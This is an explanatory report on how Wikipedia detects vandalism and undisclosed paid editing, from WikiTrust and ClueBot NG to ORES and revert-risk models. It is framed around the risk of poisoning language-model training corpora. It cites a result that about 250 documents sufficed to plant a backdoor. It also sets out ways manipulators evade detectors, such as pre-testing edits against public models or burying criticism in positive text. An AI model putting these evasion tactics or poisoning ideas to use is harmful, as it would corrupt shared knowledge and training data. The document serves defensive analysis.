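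Their results also show that test scores can mislead. On the training data, the system's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.930 in German and 0.986 in Spanish. PAN's *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2011* (2011) reports 0.706 and 0.489 on the contest's hidden test set, though the English score stayed high at 0.822. West and Lee didn't know why the German and Spanish scores fell and suggested checking the test labels for bias. The base rate probably explains part of the drop. About 30% of the German and Spanish training edits were vandalism, compared with 9.4% of the whole 2011 corpus, and the area under the curve falls as vandalism gets rarer.

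### Deletion size

Removing a true paragraph can distort an article as badly as adding a false one, so the amount of text an edit deletes looks like a natural signal for poisoning. A program computes this by comparing the words of the new revision with the old one, listing what the editor inserted, deleted and moved, and adding up the deletions.

Many of the early detectors used the net change in page size, which can hide a deletion, or edit distance, which needs the full comparison. Adler and de Alfaro's version of edit distance is:

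distance = larger of (inserted, deleted) − ½ × smaller of (inserted, deleted) + a charge for moved text

Blanking a 1,000-word page gives an edit distance of 1,000, while replacing every word with a different one gives 500. Adler and de Alfaro chose this so that authors would not lose as much reputation when someone rewrote their paragraph as when someone reverted it. A corpus builder would want the replacement to score higher, because a page of invented text is worse than an empty one.

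Blanking is easy to detect because the page shrinks to almost nothing, editors seldom have a good reason to empty an article, and a program doesn't need to interpret the text to notice. Three of the 2010 entries had a feature specifically for blanking. Wikipedia's earliest anti-vandalism bots also used hand-written rules about how much text an edit inserted or deleted. These rules raised few false alarms but missed a lot of vandalism. Adler and colleagues cite a study in which one of these bots, ClueBot, had 100% precision but caught under half of each type of vandalism and under 5% of insertions. Blanking hardly matters for training, since a filter like the 25-word minimum in *Olmo 3* would drop the empty page.

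Partial deletions are harder because good editors often make them. They move a section to another article, cut outdated news or remove a notice saying that a page needs work, and Adler and de Alfaro's program counted all of these as deletions. Undoing someone else's spam is also a deletion, sometimes a very large one. A quick removal doesn't show that the text was bad, either. Seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia and judged 85% of the short-lived text from authors with normal reputations to be good.

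None of these studies measured how much size change added by itself. Adler and colleagues put it in the metadata class and scored only the whole class, and Potthast and colleagues wrote that each feature's contribution was still unclear. The best evidence comes from West and Lee, who ranked 58 features on English edits by how much each one alone revealed about whether an edit was vandalism. Change in page size came 21st, and the number of characters added or removed came 43rd. Several counts of the editor's past activity ranked in the top ten.

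The size features were more useful in German than in English. In the set of five features that West and Lee found worked best together on German edits at the moment of the edit, characters changed ranked third and size change fifth. They note elsewhere that English Wikipedia had a filter that stopped trivial vandalism before it was saved, and that they knew of no German equivalent. If that filter was already stopping most blanking, it would explain why size was less useful for classifying the English edits that remained.

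WikiTrust used edit distance mainly to treat very small edits more leniently. That makes sense for vandalism, but an attacker could exploit it by changing a date or removing the word "not". The Tarnwick edit removed 7.6% of its page, which is well within the range of routine tidying. Deletion size would be more useful combined with the age of the deleted text and the reputation of the editors who had left it in place. WikiTrust came close to this by scoring each word and raising the score each time a reputable editor revised the page and kept the word. Its entry for the 2010 contest compared the number of words at each score before and after an edit, and an increase in words with a score of zero was a sign of vandalism. Removing old, trusted text would also have changed those counts, but none of these studies tested that case separately.

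### When, where and in what order

STiki's share of the features came from *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism via Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Revision Metadata* (West, Kannan and Lee, 2010). West, Kannan and Lee wanted to see how well a detector could work without reading any text. For labels, they used rollbacks, which are one-click reverts that Wikipedia allows only trusted editors to make, and only on blatantly unproductive edits.

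Vandalism was most common on weekdays between 8 am and 8 pm local time, and an edit made on a Tuesday was twice as likely to be vandalism as one made on a Saturday. The median registered account behind a rolled-back edit had made its first edit less than two hours earlier, compared with about two years for other edits. Editors rolled back about 12% of anonymous edits from Australia and the United States, but under 3% of those from Italy.

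The classifier covered only anonymous edits, which made up 85% of the rolled-back ones. When set to catch half of October 2009's rolled-back edits, it appeared to have a precision of 27%. West and colleagues checked a thousand of the apparent false alarms by hand and found that 30% were vandalism that nobody had rolled back, which raised the estimated precision to 49%. Revert labels had therefore understated the detector's precision by almost half, even for vandalism that a person could recognise on sight.

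Some of these signals are little use against poisoning. A paid editor also works office hours, and a country's average counts against every honest person who edits from there. Anyone can now rent a connection in another country, though West and colleagues thought location would be harder to fake than wording. Time of day ranked last of the 58 English features the following year, when West and Lee used universal time instead of local time. None of these detectors looked for clusters of edits just before a snapshot.

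Later work analyzed sequences of edits rather than single edits. *VEWS* (Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian, 2015) studied about 33,000 accounts, roughly half of them blocked for vandalism. It looked at each pair of consecutive edits by an account, including how quickly the second followed the first and whether it was on the same page, a closely linked one or an unrelated one. These patterns separated vandals from other editors with more than 85% accuracy, without any information about reverts. The task would be much harder on the live site, where most accounts are not vandals. Still, analyzing sequences suits coordinated manipulation better than most of the PAN features do, because each edit in a campaign may look fine on its own.

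### What became of WikiTrust

WikiTrust needed a word-by-word history of every page, updated as people edited. In 2010 its developers opened a public service, since closed, that returned an estimate for any revision of English Wikipedia, but they promised to maintain it only "as time and resources allow".

The signals that took less computation stayed in use longer. West and Lee had already tried replacing WikiTrust's survival score with a hash comparison that found only exact reverts. It needed no word histories and ranked fourth of the 58 features in English, where WikiTrust's score ranked first. Wikimedia now finds reverts in much the same way. More recent detectors also still use account age and the size of a change as inputs. Word-level survival mostly fell out of use. WikiTrust had treated a revert as the extreme end of a scale, whereas newer models are trained to predict whether an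 edit will be reverted.

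## Vandalism detectors in daily use: ClueBot NG, ORES and revert-risk models

While WikiTrust faded, other detectors went into daily use. ClueBot NG, a volunteer-run bot, has been reverting vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. ORES, a Wikimedia Foundation service, scores edits for patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits. The foundation's newer revert-risk models do a similar job in more languages. All three target vandalism, and their mistakes mainly affect newcomers and people who edit without an account.

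### ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG replaced the original ClueBot's hand-written rules with machine learning. According to the bot's Wikipedia page, a simple classifier scores the words in an edit by how often they have appeared in vandalism. A neural network combines that score with other facts about the edit and its author to produce a vandalism score between 0 and 1. The network learned from edits that people had labelled. If an edit scores above a threshold and no exemption applies, the bot reverts it and leaves a message on the editor's talk page.

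ClueBot NG's operators choose a maximum false positive rate, then run the network on labelled edits that it didn't see in training and pick the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate. *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), part of Wikipedia's approval process for bots, gives the rate during the November 2010 trial as 0.25%, or one good edit in 400. According to the bot's page, this setting caught about 55% of vandalism, and a later limit of 0.1% caught about 40%.

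Some trial participants objected to reverts of good-faith edits. One wrote that it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face a difficult appeal. The reply was that false positives were essentially inevitable, and that most people considered a rate of 0.25% acceptable.

If 7.4% of edits are vandalism, as in the 2010 PAN corpus, a 0.25% false positive rate and 55% recall mean that about 5% of ClueBot NG's reverts remove good edits. In practice, people undid about 16% of its reverts in the early years and about 8% by June 2023, according to Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* These undo rates are not true error rates, because vandals sometimes restore their own work and some wrongful reverts stand because the newcomer gives up.

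The bot also made only 150 to 200 reverts a day in the year to June 2023, compared with 1,500 to 2,500 a day between 2010 and early 2013. Its maintainer said that, as far as they knew, nobody had retrained the model since its approval. The drop in reverts may reflect better edits, other filters that stop vandalism before it is saved, or limits on the server that hosts the bot. At its 2023 rate, the bot's reverts would make up only about 2% of the exact restorations that xcollazo counted on one day in March 2026.

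People undo about 14 of ClueBot NG's reverts a day, which is 8 percent of its daily 150 to 200. English Wikipedia gets roughly 150,000 human edits a day, so this happens to about one edit in 10,000. That is close to the false positive rate of one in 12,500 that a detector needed in the earlier example of a rare campaign. ClueBot NG keeps its rate this low by acting only on blatant cases, which a careful campaign would avoid.

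The exemptions keep the bot out of edit wars with established editors, but they would also help a patient attacker, whose account gets the same protection once it has made enough harmless edits. The maintainer posted two days of logs from August 2023, covering 363 edits that the bot had classed as vandalism. The bot reverted 273 of them, and another editor reverted 28 first. The bot left the other 62 alone, 25 because of the editor's edit count and 36 because it had reverted before.

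### ORES

Halfaker and Geiger (2019) describe ORES, a public web service that scores any edit within seconds. Patrollers can start with the most suspicious edits and decide for themselves whether to revert them. ORES hosted 110 classifiers for 44 languages, including some that rate whole articles or sort them by topic. Volunteers can choose and label the training data for their own language, so the labels can come from people's judgments rather than from reverts.

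ORES has one classifier that estimates whether an edit damages the article and another that estimates whether the editor acted in good faith. Patrollers can use the good-faith score to tell a clumsy newcomer from a vandal. That score is less useful against poisoning, because a competent attacker makes edits that look well intentioned. ORES is also weak at detecting articles written for pay, which tend to be tidy.

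ORES's damage classifier uses lists of swear words and informal words, along with facts about the page, the edit and the editor. Word lists ignore context, and somebody has to compile them for each language. *StRE* (Sarkar, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) compared ORES with a neural network that read the sentence before and after each edit. On heavily edited pages, ORES had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.63 to 0.76, depending on the subject, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for the network. But the comparison favoured the network, which had trained on other edits to the same pages. Bad edits were also unusually common in the data, which raises both sets of scores.

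A copy of the foundation's project page *Moderator Tools/Automoderator* says that the ORES damage model "has not been trained in a long time".

### The multilingual revert-risk model

*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) shows how its model works using an edit from July 2022. Somebody added "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" to the English Wikipedia article on balaclavas, with the edit comment "grammar".

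A program compares the new revision with its parent and lists the sentences that the editor inserted, removed or changed. It also counts the changes to each kind of content, such as words, references and images. Four copies of Google's language model multilingual BERT then score the text: one trained on insertions, one on removals, one on before-and-after pairs of changed sentences, and one on page titles, since some subjects attract more bad edits than others. A final classifier, built from decision trees, combines these scores with the change in page size, the language, and facts about the editor, including whether they have an account. It outputs the edit's revert risk, an estimate of the probability that somebody will revert the edit.

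The training data covered 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022. The team labeled each edit by whether it had been reverted, and 8% had been. They left out bot edits, discussion pages and edits that create a new page, so the model has no training examples for judging new articles.

The researchers tested the new model on the following week's edits. In the languages that ORES also covered, it had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for ORES. In the other languages, it scored 0.873. A crude rule that rejects every edit by someone without an account scored 0.75.

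With the threshold set to catch 75% of reverted edits, the new model's precision was 28%, compared with 22% for ORES. About 7% of the test edits had been reverted, so at that setting the new model would flag roughly 15% of good edits, about 60 times the rate in ClueBot NG's trial. Patrollers check the flagged edits by hand, and the foundation's engineers chose to accept a false-positive rate of about 15% when they analysed a similar filter for German Wikipedia, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

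The language models performed worst on deletions. The copy that scored removed sentences had an AUROC of 0.66 on its own, compared with 0.74 for inserted sentences and 0.75 for changed ones, probably because a removed sentence usually looks fine whether or not the removal was justified. In the invented Tarnwick case, for example, the paragraph about the court fine would read the same if an honest editor had cut it for lack of sources.

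### The Wikidata detector

In 2017, a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to people who asked. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case and describes a new vandalism detector for Wikidata.

A Wikidata fact has three parts, such as Bulgaria, anthem, and the name of a song. The detector turns each changed fact into a line of text, replacing Wikidata's numeric codes with English names, and adds a prefix that marks the edit as an insertion, removal or change. One multilingual language model scores every line. A final classifier combines the average score with details such as the account's age and the time since the item last changed.

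The dataset holds 4.8 million edits made between September 2021 and September 2023, with the last three months set aside for testing. The model's AUROC was 0.924. To find 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would have to check 29% of edits with the model, compared with 55% with ORES.

The team also asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 of the test edits as ones to keep or revert. The detector did slightly better on these labels, with an AUROC of 0.932, but the team excluded 245 edits that the editor was unsure about. Careful manipulation would probably be most common among edits that an expert can't classify at a glance, so this test is little evidence of how well the detector would catch it.

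Languages other than English remain a weak point. On Wikidata, edits to non-English text had more than twice the revert rate of edits to English text, and vandalism in non-English text stayed up more than twice as long.

### Bias against unregistered editors

In the 2023 test data, editors reverted about 24% of edits by people without an account and about 3% of edits by people with one. Having no account is therefore a strong warning sign, and it was the most influential of the new model's 137 features. Editors still kept about three quarters of the edits made without an account.

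Trokhymovych and colleagues measured bias with a ratio:

flag ratio = share of unregistered editors' edits that the model flags / share of registered editors' edits that it flags

For actual reverts, the ratio was 7.9. A model with a higher ratio penalizes edits made without an account more than patrollers' decisions would justify. The table gives results for four detectors, with an estimate of how many good edits each would flag if 7% of edits were bad.

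| Detector | AUROC | Precision at 75% recall | Good edits flagged, per 1,000 | Flag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.84 | 22% | 200 | 20.0 |
| New model, all features | 0.88 | 28% | 145 | 9.5 |
| New model without facts about the editor | 0.84 | 20% | 226 | 3.1 |
| The same, trained only on unregistered editors' edits | 0.79 | 15% | 320 | 2.1 |

Most of the gain over ORES came without a trade-off, since the full model was more accurate and had less than half of ORES's flag ratio.

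Removing all information about the editor cut the ratio further, to 3.1, but the AUROC fell back to 0.84 and the number of good edits flagged rose by more than half. Many of the extra false alarms would fall on registered editors. Trokhymovych and colleagues kept the editor features because they considered a ratio close to 7.9 the fairest result.

That standard depends on patrollers being fair. If they check unregistered editors' work more closely, or revert it with less cause, 7.9 already includes their bias, and a model that matches 7.9 reproduces that bias.

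The Wikidata team's detector had a flag ratio of 4.4, compared with 5.7 for ORES. A version that ignored information about the editor had a ratio of 2.1, but the team chose the full detector because it was more accurate and could score edits even when it couldn't process their content.

### What wrongful reverts do to newcomers

People may not make a second edit if their first is reverted within seconds. Halfaker and Geiger summarise several studies of this problem, including one from 2013 that they wrote with Jonathan Morgan and John Riedl. Wikipedia grew so fast between 2005 and 2007 that its volunteers began using automatic predictions and standard warning messages, which replaced personal contact with new editors. According to the studies, this change caused a steady decline in the number of active editors.

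Much of this evidence is historical, and the effect of reverts is hard to separate from other changes as Wikipedia matured. But the Wikidata team also cites work linking reverts to lower newcomer retention, and made avoiding undue harm to good-faith editors one of its design requirements.

A corpus filter would do less harm of this kind, because an editor whose sentence is left out of a training set gets no warning and still sees it on Wikipedia. But if the filter mostly drops text by unregistered editors and newcomers, the corpus may lose recent corrections, local knowledge and whole subjects that established editors neglect.

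Wrongful reverts also weaken the signals such a filter depends on. If fewer newcomers stay, fewer people watch obscure pages, and more bad edits survive there without a revert.

### What revert labels leave out

A model trained on reverts learns to predict which edits patrollers will undo. For crude vandalism, this is nearly the same as finding bad edits, but the model can rate disguised manipulation as low-risk if patrollers have missed similar edits in the past.

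Suppose that 1,000 edits resemble the Tarnwick one. If 300 of them are dishonest and patrollers notice only a tenth of those, the labels will show 30 reverts. For edits of this kind:

revert risk = share that are dishonest × chance that somebody notices = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

A perfectly trained model would give each of these edits a revert risk of 3%. The average for all edits is about 7%, so the model would rank these as safer than usual even though nearly a third are dishonest. More training data wouldn't help, because the other 270 dishonest edits would still count as good.

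Researchers have put more work into the opposite error, in which a good edit is labeled bad because someone reverted it. In an edit war, where two sides keep undoing each other's changes, about half of the reverted edits may be attempts to remove vandalism. Both teams led by Trokhymovych therefore filtered out edit wars, and the Wikidata team also dropped edits that people undid themselves. Together, the two filters removed 57.7% of the edits marked as reverted in Wikidata's records, so anyone using the raw labels would start with mostly unreliable examples of vandalism.

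Sarkar and colleagues used a survival score much like WikiTrust's instead of revert labels. They averaged it over up to ten later revisions and labelled an edit damaging if the average was below zero. This handles partial reverts better than revert labels do, but like WikiTrust, it is weak on pages that nobody watches. It can also be harsh, since it labelled 28% of their 21.8 million edits as damaging.

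The scores may also reinforce the gap. Patrollers look first at high-scoring edits, so low-scoring edits get less attention and fewer reverts. If those outcomes become the labels for the next model, it will also give such edits low scores. Having people label a random sample of edits, including ones that nobody reverted, would break this cycle, but they would have to check sources to recognise an edit like the Tarnwick one.

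### Testing edits in advance

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn in the Wikidata paper that publishing their code and data could let bad actors design edits that escape detection. They published both anyway so that the community could audit and improve the detector and other researchers could build on it.

The risk applies to any detector that outsiders can run. A low score on a public model is weak evidence that an edit is honest, since a careful attacker could have checked the score beforehand. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent volunteers from finding its biases. A corpus builder can also rely more on what happens after an edit, because attackers can't find out in advance whether independent editors will read the page and keep the text.

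### Which detectors run in 2026

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, from early 2026, still lists ClueBot NG as English Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot. It also lists bots for eight other Wikipedias, but the Bulgarian bot stopped in August 2025 and the Portuguese one seems to have been inactive since 2020.

Automoderator, which automatically reverts edits with a high enough revert risk, has replaced the bot on Spanish Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation built it, and each wiki's volunteers decide whether to use it and set the threshold. It normally uses a simpler revert-risk model that doesn't depend on the language of the text. The foundation advises communities that switch to the multilingual model to start with a threshold of about 0.99 and lower it as they check for errors (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Announce multilingual revert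 risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*). Ukrainian Wikipedia turned Automoderator off after reviewing the simpler model's false positives.

The multilingual model became available in Automoderator on 11 March 2026, almost three years after its publication. Only Bengali Wikipedia had switched to it by then, and its setup was broken, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *set AutoModeratorMultiLingualRevertRisk with available wikis*. In May, Italian Wikipedia was testing Automoderator in a mode that logs edits without reverting them, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fix duplicate log entries in Automoderator* (2026).

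Thresholds don't transfer well between wikis. The foundation had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.87 on the multilingual model's score would give an error rate of about 1%. Its analysts applied that threshold to 4,508 edits from one week in January 2026 on Simple English Wikipedia. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, but people and bots together had reverted only 509. At least 70 of the model's reverts, or about one in eight, would therefore have been of edits that no person or bot had reverted. Some of those may have been bad edits that nobody caught, but one participant in the analysis doubted that the wiki's editors had missed that many.

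The same analysis reports that people other than the original author undid 6.2% of the reverts by Simple English's existing bot. The bot made only about 32 reverts that week, so this percentage represents two reverts. On Romanian Wikipedia, where a volunteer's bot already used the multilingual model with a threshold of 0.95, the figure was 1.7%.

ORES's older models remain in use alongside the new ones. The Wikidata paper describes ORES as Wikidata's production system in 2025. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation has been adding revert-risk filters to Wikipedias that never had the ORES damage and good-faith models. Computing time also slows the change. An engineer estimated that the multilingual model would take about 35 hours to score one week of human edits to English Wikipedia, and as of early 2026 the foundation's stored stream of scores held only the simpler model's predictions.

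### Temporary accounts

Until recently, the edit history showed an unregistered editor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Outsiders could use it to estimate the editor's country, recognise a company's or government's network, and notice several edits from the same connection. English Wikipedia stopped showing these addresses on 4 November 2025, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. An edit without a login now appears under a temporary account name such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). More than a thousand other wikis had already made the change, and Wikidata and Spanish Wikipedia followed later that month.

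Administrators and some other trusted users, about 800 people on English Wikipedia, can still see the IP addresses behind temporary accounts. They may use the addresses to investigate abuse, but the 2026 rules forbid them to link an account to its address in a public block reason, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*. A corpus builder can't get the addresses from the public history of new edits.

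Outsiders can therefore no longer use the location signals that West and colleagues used in 2010, at least for new edits. Coordination is also harder to see, because edits from five browsers in one office used to share an IP address or a range of addresses but now appear under five unrelated names. One small gain is that a temporary account is tied to a browser cookie, so it can connect edits by one person whose IP address keeps changing, until the person clears the cookie.

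Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared 30 days before and after the switch to temporary accounts on English and Spanish Wikipedia, Wikidata and Commons, Wikimedia's media library. The number of edits, the share made without a login and the total number of blocks didn't change significantly, although a smaller share of the blocks targeted IP addresses. These totals don't measure whether patrollers are missing more coordinated accounts.

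Patrollers on English Wikipedia complained that the new temporary accounts made their work harder. In response, the Wikimedia Foundation worked on a tool that groups temporary accounts that may be connected, and surveyed patrollers in April 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey* records 676 responses, but the foundation had shared the results only internally.

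Detectors can still detect whether an editor was logged in, so the revert-risk model's most influential feature is still available. But older code that identifies unregistered editors by an IP address in the author field would treat every temporary account as a registered editor. This would lower the revert-risk scores of the edits that patrollers undo most often.

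## Orangemoody and the classifier trained to find paid accounts

The multilingual revert-risk model has no training examples of new articles, which are one of the main things paid editors sell. An advertisement for a small company can pass for a beginner's first article, and editors who object to it usually ask for its deletion, which leaves no revert. Researchers who wanted to detect such articles needed examples from accounts known to be paid, and they got most of them from investigations by Wikipedia's volunteers. The best known of these investigations ended in August 2015.

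### The Orangemoody accounts

On 31 August 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that English Wikipedia's editors had blocked 381 accounts for undisclosed paid editing. Investigators named the case Orangemoody, after the first account they found. Editors also deleted 210 articles that the accounts had created, mostly about businesses, business people and artists.

Newcomers to Wikipedia can submit a draft article for an experienced volunteer to review, and reviewers decline many drafts because they read like advertisements. The Orangemoody group searched declined drafts and deleted articles for likely clients, then offered to get the text published for a fee, a method that investigators quoted by Slate (2015) called "a new wrinkle" in paid editing. Once a client had paid, the group asked for more money every month to maintain and defend the page, $30 in at least one case.

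Some of the accounts posed as administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block users. According to The Independent's *Wikipedia rocked by 'rogue editors' blackmail scam targeting small businesses and celebrities*, Wikipedia said some of the demands amounted to blackmail, and the group may have been involved in some of the rejections. The Independent interviewed victims including a holiday company, an online toy shop and a stunt double, according to The Signpost's *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015).

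A few trusted volunteers have a permission called CheckUser, which lets them see the IP addresses and other technical details behind registered accounts. They found evidence of the group's activity from April to August and suspected that it had started earlier. The edits were so similar that the community believed one coordinated group had made them. Foundation staff helped with the investigation, which took about two months and did not establish who ran the accounts.

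A corpus builder could have looked for the similar edits but would not have had access to the CheckUser records. Editor reputation would probably have added little. There were more accounts than deleted articles, so many accounts may have had only a short editing record to score.

A short holding period wouldn't have helped much either. An article the group published in April could have stayed up until the end of August, and any snapshot in between would have included it. The number of articles is also close to the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The Orangemoody articles were not an attack of that kind, because they promoted many different clients and repeated no trigger phrase, but they show that a small-time fraud could get about that many pages onto English Wikipedia.

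### Wiki-PR

The Orangemoody accounts were breaking a year-old rule. In June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation had changed its terms of use to require anyone paid for editing to disclose it. In 2013, editors had blocked more than 250 accounts that they linked to Wiki-PR, a Texas firm that openly sold Wikipedia editing and claimed to manage the pages of more than 12,000 clients. Sue Gardner, then the foundation's executive director, put the number of suspected paid accounts at "perhaps as many as several hundred" in a statement reprinted by infoDOCKET (2013).

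To make clients look important enough for a Wikipedia article, Wiki-PR planted stories about them on websites that accept contributions from anyone, then cited those stories on Wikipedia. It used the same websites repeatedly, which helped investigators find more of its articles. Customers who spoke to journalists confirmed the firm's involvement. A builder who works from a dataset without references, like the earlier Hugging Face set, can't look for repeated use of the same websites.

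### From investigations to training data

Volunteers had discussed automating the search by August 2016, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Epic] Paid editing (COI) detection model* (COI means conflict of interest). One participant proposed a weighted score that would give an article points if it was long and its author had made fewer than 50 edits to articles, if it cited press releases, if it had a section on products or awards, or if the author's username resembled the title. Another suggested counting references, because paid editors had learned that articles with many citations were harder to delete and now tended to add too many.

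Four participants in Wikipedia's paid-editing work then published a list of known accounts. TonyBallioni, Heilman and colleagues (2018), in *Known Undisclosed Paid Editors (English Wikipedia)*, sorted the accounts by behaviour:

- Throwaway accounts make just over ten minor edits, wait a few days, post a promotional article in one large edit, and go silent. They were the most numerous and had the clearest pattern.
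- Obvious beginners make many mistakes and often turn out to be a company's own staff. Editors already handled these cases fairly well.
- Long-lived paid accounts keep working until somebody catches them, and only then does the owner start another. They are harder to detect because there are fewer examples and the pattern takes a long time to appear.

The list was incomplete, and TonyBallioni and colleagues warned that an account missing from it could still be paid. It also contained only accounts that somebody had caught, so a classifier trained on it would learn most about throwaway accounts and nothing about firms that had escaped notice.

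### The 2020 classifier

Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, trained what they described as the first system for identifying undisclosed paid articles. According to Bayer's review, *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*, they started with 1,006 accounts from 23 sockpuppet investigations and added 98 they had identified manually. For comparison, they took new articles from March 2019 whose authors had made fewer than 200 edits, checked them manually, and kept those whose authors appeared not to be paid.

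The researchers tried three standard classification methods on fairly simple features. Some described the article, such as its number of categories, and others described the account, such as the average time between its edits and the share of its edits that changed fewer than 10 bytes.

| What the system classified | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, using article and account features | 0.983 | 0.913 |
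| Accounts, using account features only | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Average precision is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, which the PAN contests used as a measure. The article system did better with both kinds of features than with either alone. It also outperformed ORES, but that was easy to do because ORES is weak on paid articles.

Joshi and colleagues mostly left coordination out of the detector. They did draw a network linking any two articles edited by the same person, and found that paid articles were less connected than ordinary ones. Paid accounts edited only the few pages they were promoting, while genuine editors moved around within a subject. But Bayer notes that these results don't seem to have gone into the classifier. It apparently judged each account by itself, even though the accounts came from organised groups.

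### Small edits made to gain permissions

The share of edits under 10 bytes was among the most effective features because of how Wikipedia grants permissions. A new account becomes "autoconfirmed" once it is four days old and has made ten edits. It can then publish an article directly instead of sending a draft for review. The easiest way to reach ten edits is to make tiny changes, such as fixing commas.

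Suppose a throwaway account makes ten such corrections, pauses, and then posts a 6,000-byte article about a client. Ten of its 11 edits, or 91%, are under 10 bytes. An honest newcomer who spends a month adding sentences and references to local history articles would have a much lower share. A vandalism detector would be right to ignore each small edit, because it is harmless, but the combination of tiny edits, a pause, and a large polished article is evidence of paid editing.

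The invented Brookfield77 account, with its 11 earlier edits, fits the first part of this pattern. But it changed an existing article, so the classifier for paid articles would have been the wrong tool. The account classifier might have flagged Brookfield77 if most of those 11 edits were tiny.

Honest people can produce the same record. A fan who wants to write about a local band also has to make ten edits first, and many beginners correct typos anyway. On Wikimedia Phabricator, one participant asked how a model would tell paid editors from fans who make similar edits. A second worried about people who declare their paid work, as the rules require. Aaron Halfaker, who also worked on ORES, suggested using the model to detect promotion and checking separately whether the editor had made a disclosure. The second participant warned that without the disclosure check, a large share of the flagged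 cases might be legitimate.

### Flagging half of the new articles

SmartSE, an editor who had assembled the dataset and generated many of the features, commented below Bayer's review soon after it appeared in The Signpost. SmartSE wrote that the system had been "classifying 50%" of unseen articles as paid when last checked, which made it little help in practice. The comment concerns an earlier version, and SmartSE acknowledged that the researchers might have improved it since. But that version's test scores had been "pretty similar" to the published ones.

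This is one person's recollection, without a sample size or a list of the articles. It still deserves some weight because SmartSE knew the data well and had wanted the project to work. In the earlier discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, SmartSE had called the first results promising and planned to review the system's output on new articles by hand.

The precision formula shows how bad a 50% flag rate is. Its denominator is the share of all articles that the detector flags, and recall can't exceed 100%, so:

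precision ≤ base rate / share of articles flagged

Nobody knows what share of new articles is paid. If it is 5%, a detector that flags half of all new articles can't have a precision above 10%. For its precision to reach 50%, at least a quarter of new articles would have to be paid.

The next table compares that outcome with a detector that works as well on new articles as the published scores suggest.

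The figures for the better detector assume 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.98.

| Per 1,000 new articles, 50 of them paid | Detector as good as its test scores | Detector that flags half |
|---|---|---|
| Paid articles flagged | 45 | at most 50 |
| Legitimate articles flagged | about 48 | at least 450 |
| Precision | 49% | at most 10% |

A low base rate is therefore enough to make a detector with an excellent AUROC wrong about half the articles it flags. But it doesn't account for the detector flagging 500 articles instead of about 93. To flag that many, the detector must have had a false positive rate close to 50% on new articles.

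The threshold may simply have been too low. That wouldn't affect the AUROC, and a higher threshold would fix it. But SmartSE thought the system needed much more training data, which suggests that the ranking had also become worse.

The comparison articles are a likely cause. A manual check for signs of payment probably removed many doubtful articles, which are the hardest to classify. Most of the paid accounts also came from a list published in April 2018, while the comparison articles dated from March 2019, so the classifier may have partly learned differences between years. Bayer also raises the possibility that the 23 investigations represented a few agencies' habits and the system had overfitted to them. Training on some investigations and testing on others would be a better check.

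### Whether paid editors would adapt

Other commenters below the review doubted that the small-edit signal would last. An editor named Nosebagbear thought that professionals could easily change how they made their first ten edits. Adding a 30-byte phrase each time instead of a comma would take about 300 characters of typing and cut the throwaway account's share of tiny edits from 91% to zero. Another commenter, Nemo, cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

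Bri, who had contributed labelled data to the project, replied that paid editors differ widely in skill. Firms with rich corporate or political clients probably keep track of how Wikipedia investigates and adjust to it. Less skilled operators can't adapt as quickly, and they produce most of the work that volunteers have to clean up. A tool that dealt with them would leave people more time for difficult cases. Nemo objected that this meant focusing on the manipulation that matters least.

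Bri's argument is strong for Wikipedia, where volunteers' time is scarce. It is weaker for a corpus builder worried about deliberate poisoning, because an attacker who has studied snapshots and training pipelines is probably as capable as the skilled firms. Still, removing a lot of crude advertising would improve the corpus.

There is some evidence that skilled firms adapt. In 2020, an agency told volunteers investigating paid editing on French Wikipedia that it couldn't remove well-sourced criticism because other editors would restore it. It proposed hiding the criticism inside new, positive text instead, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020). Such an edit has a deletion size of zero. If Brookfield77 had used this method, the court fine would at least have stayed in the corpus, though with positive text around it.

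The same year, Smallbones (2020), in *Paid editing with political connections*, described a firm with 12 sockpuppets that would probably have escaped notice if not for two seemingly minor editing mistakes. Some participants on Wikimedia Phabricator had already worried that their discussion of detection methods could help such firms, and one asked to make it invitation-only.

### Whether anyone deployed it

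The researchers were working with Wikipedia on a possible deployment in the summer of 2020, but there is no sign that the classifier went into regular use. In a March 2026 copy of the Wikimedia Phabricator task for a paid-editing model, the task was still open, with low priority. A later commenter on the task offered a different model, which ranks articles by how promotional they are, but the task records no deployment of that model either.

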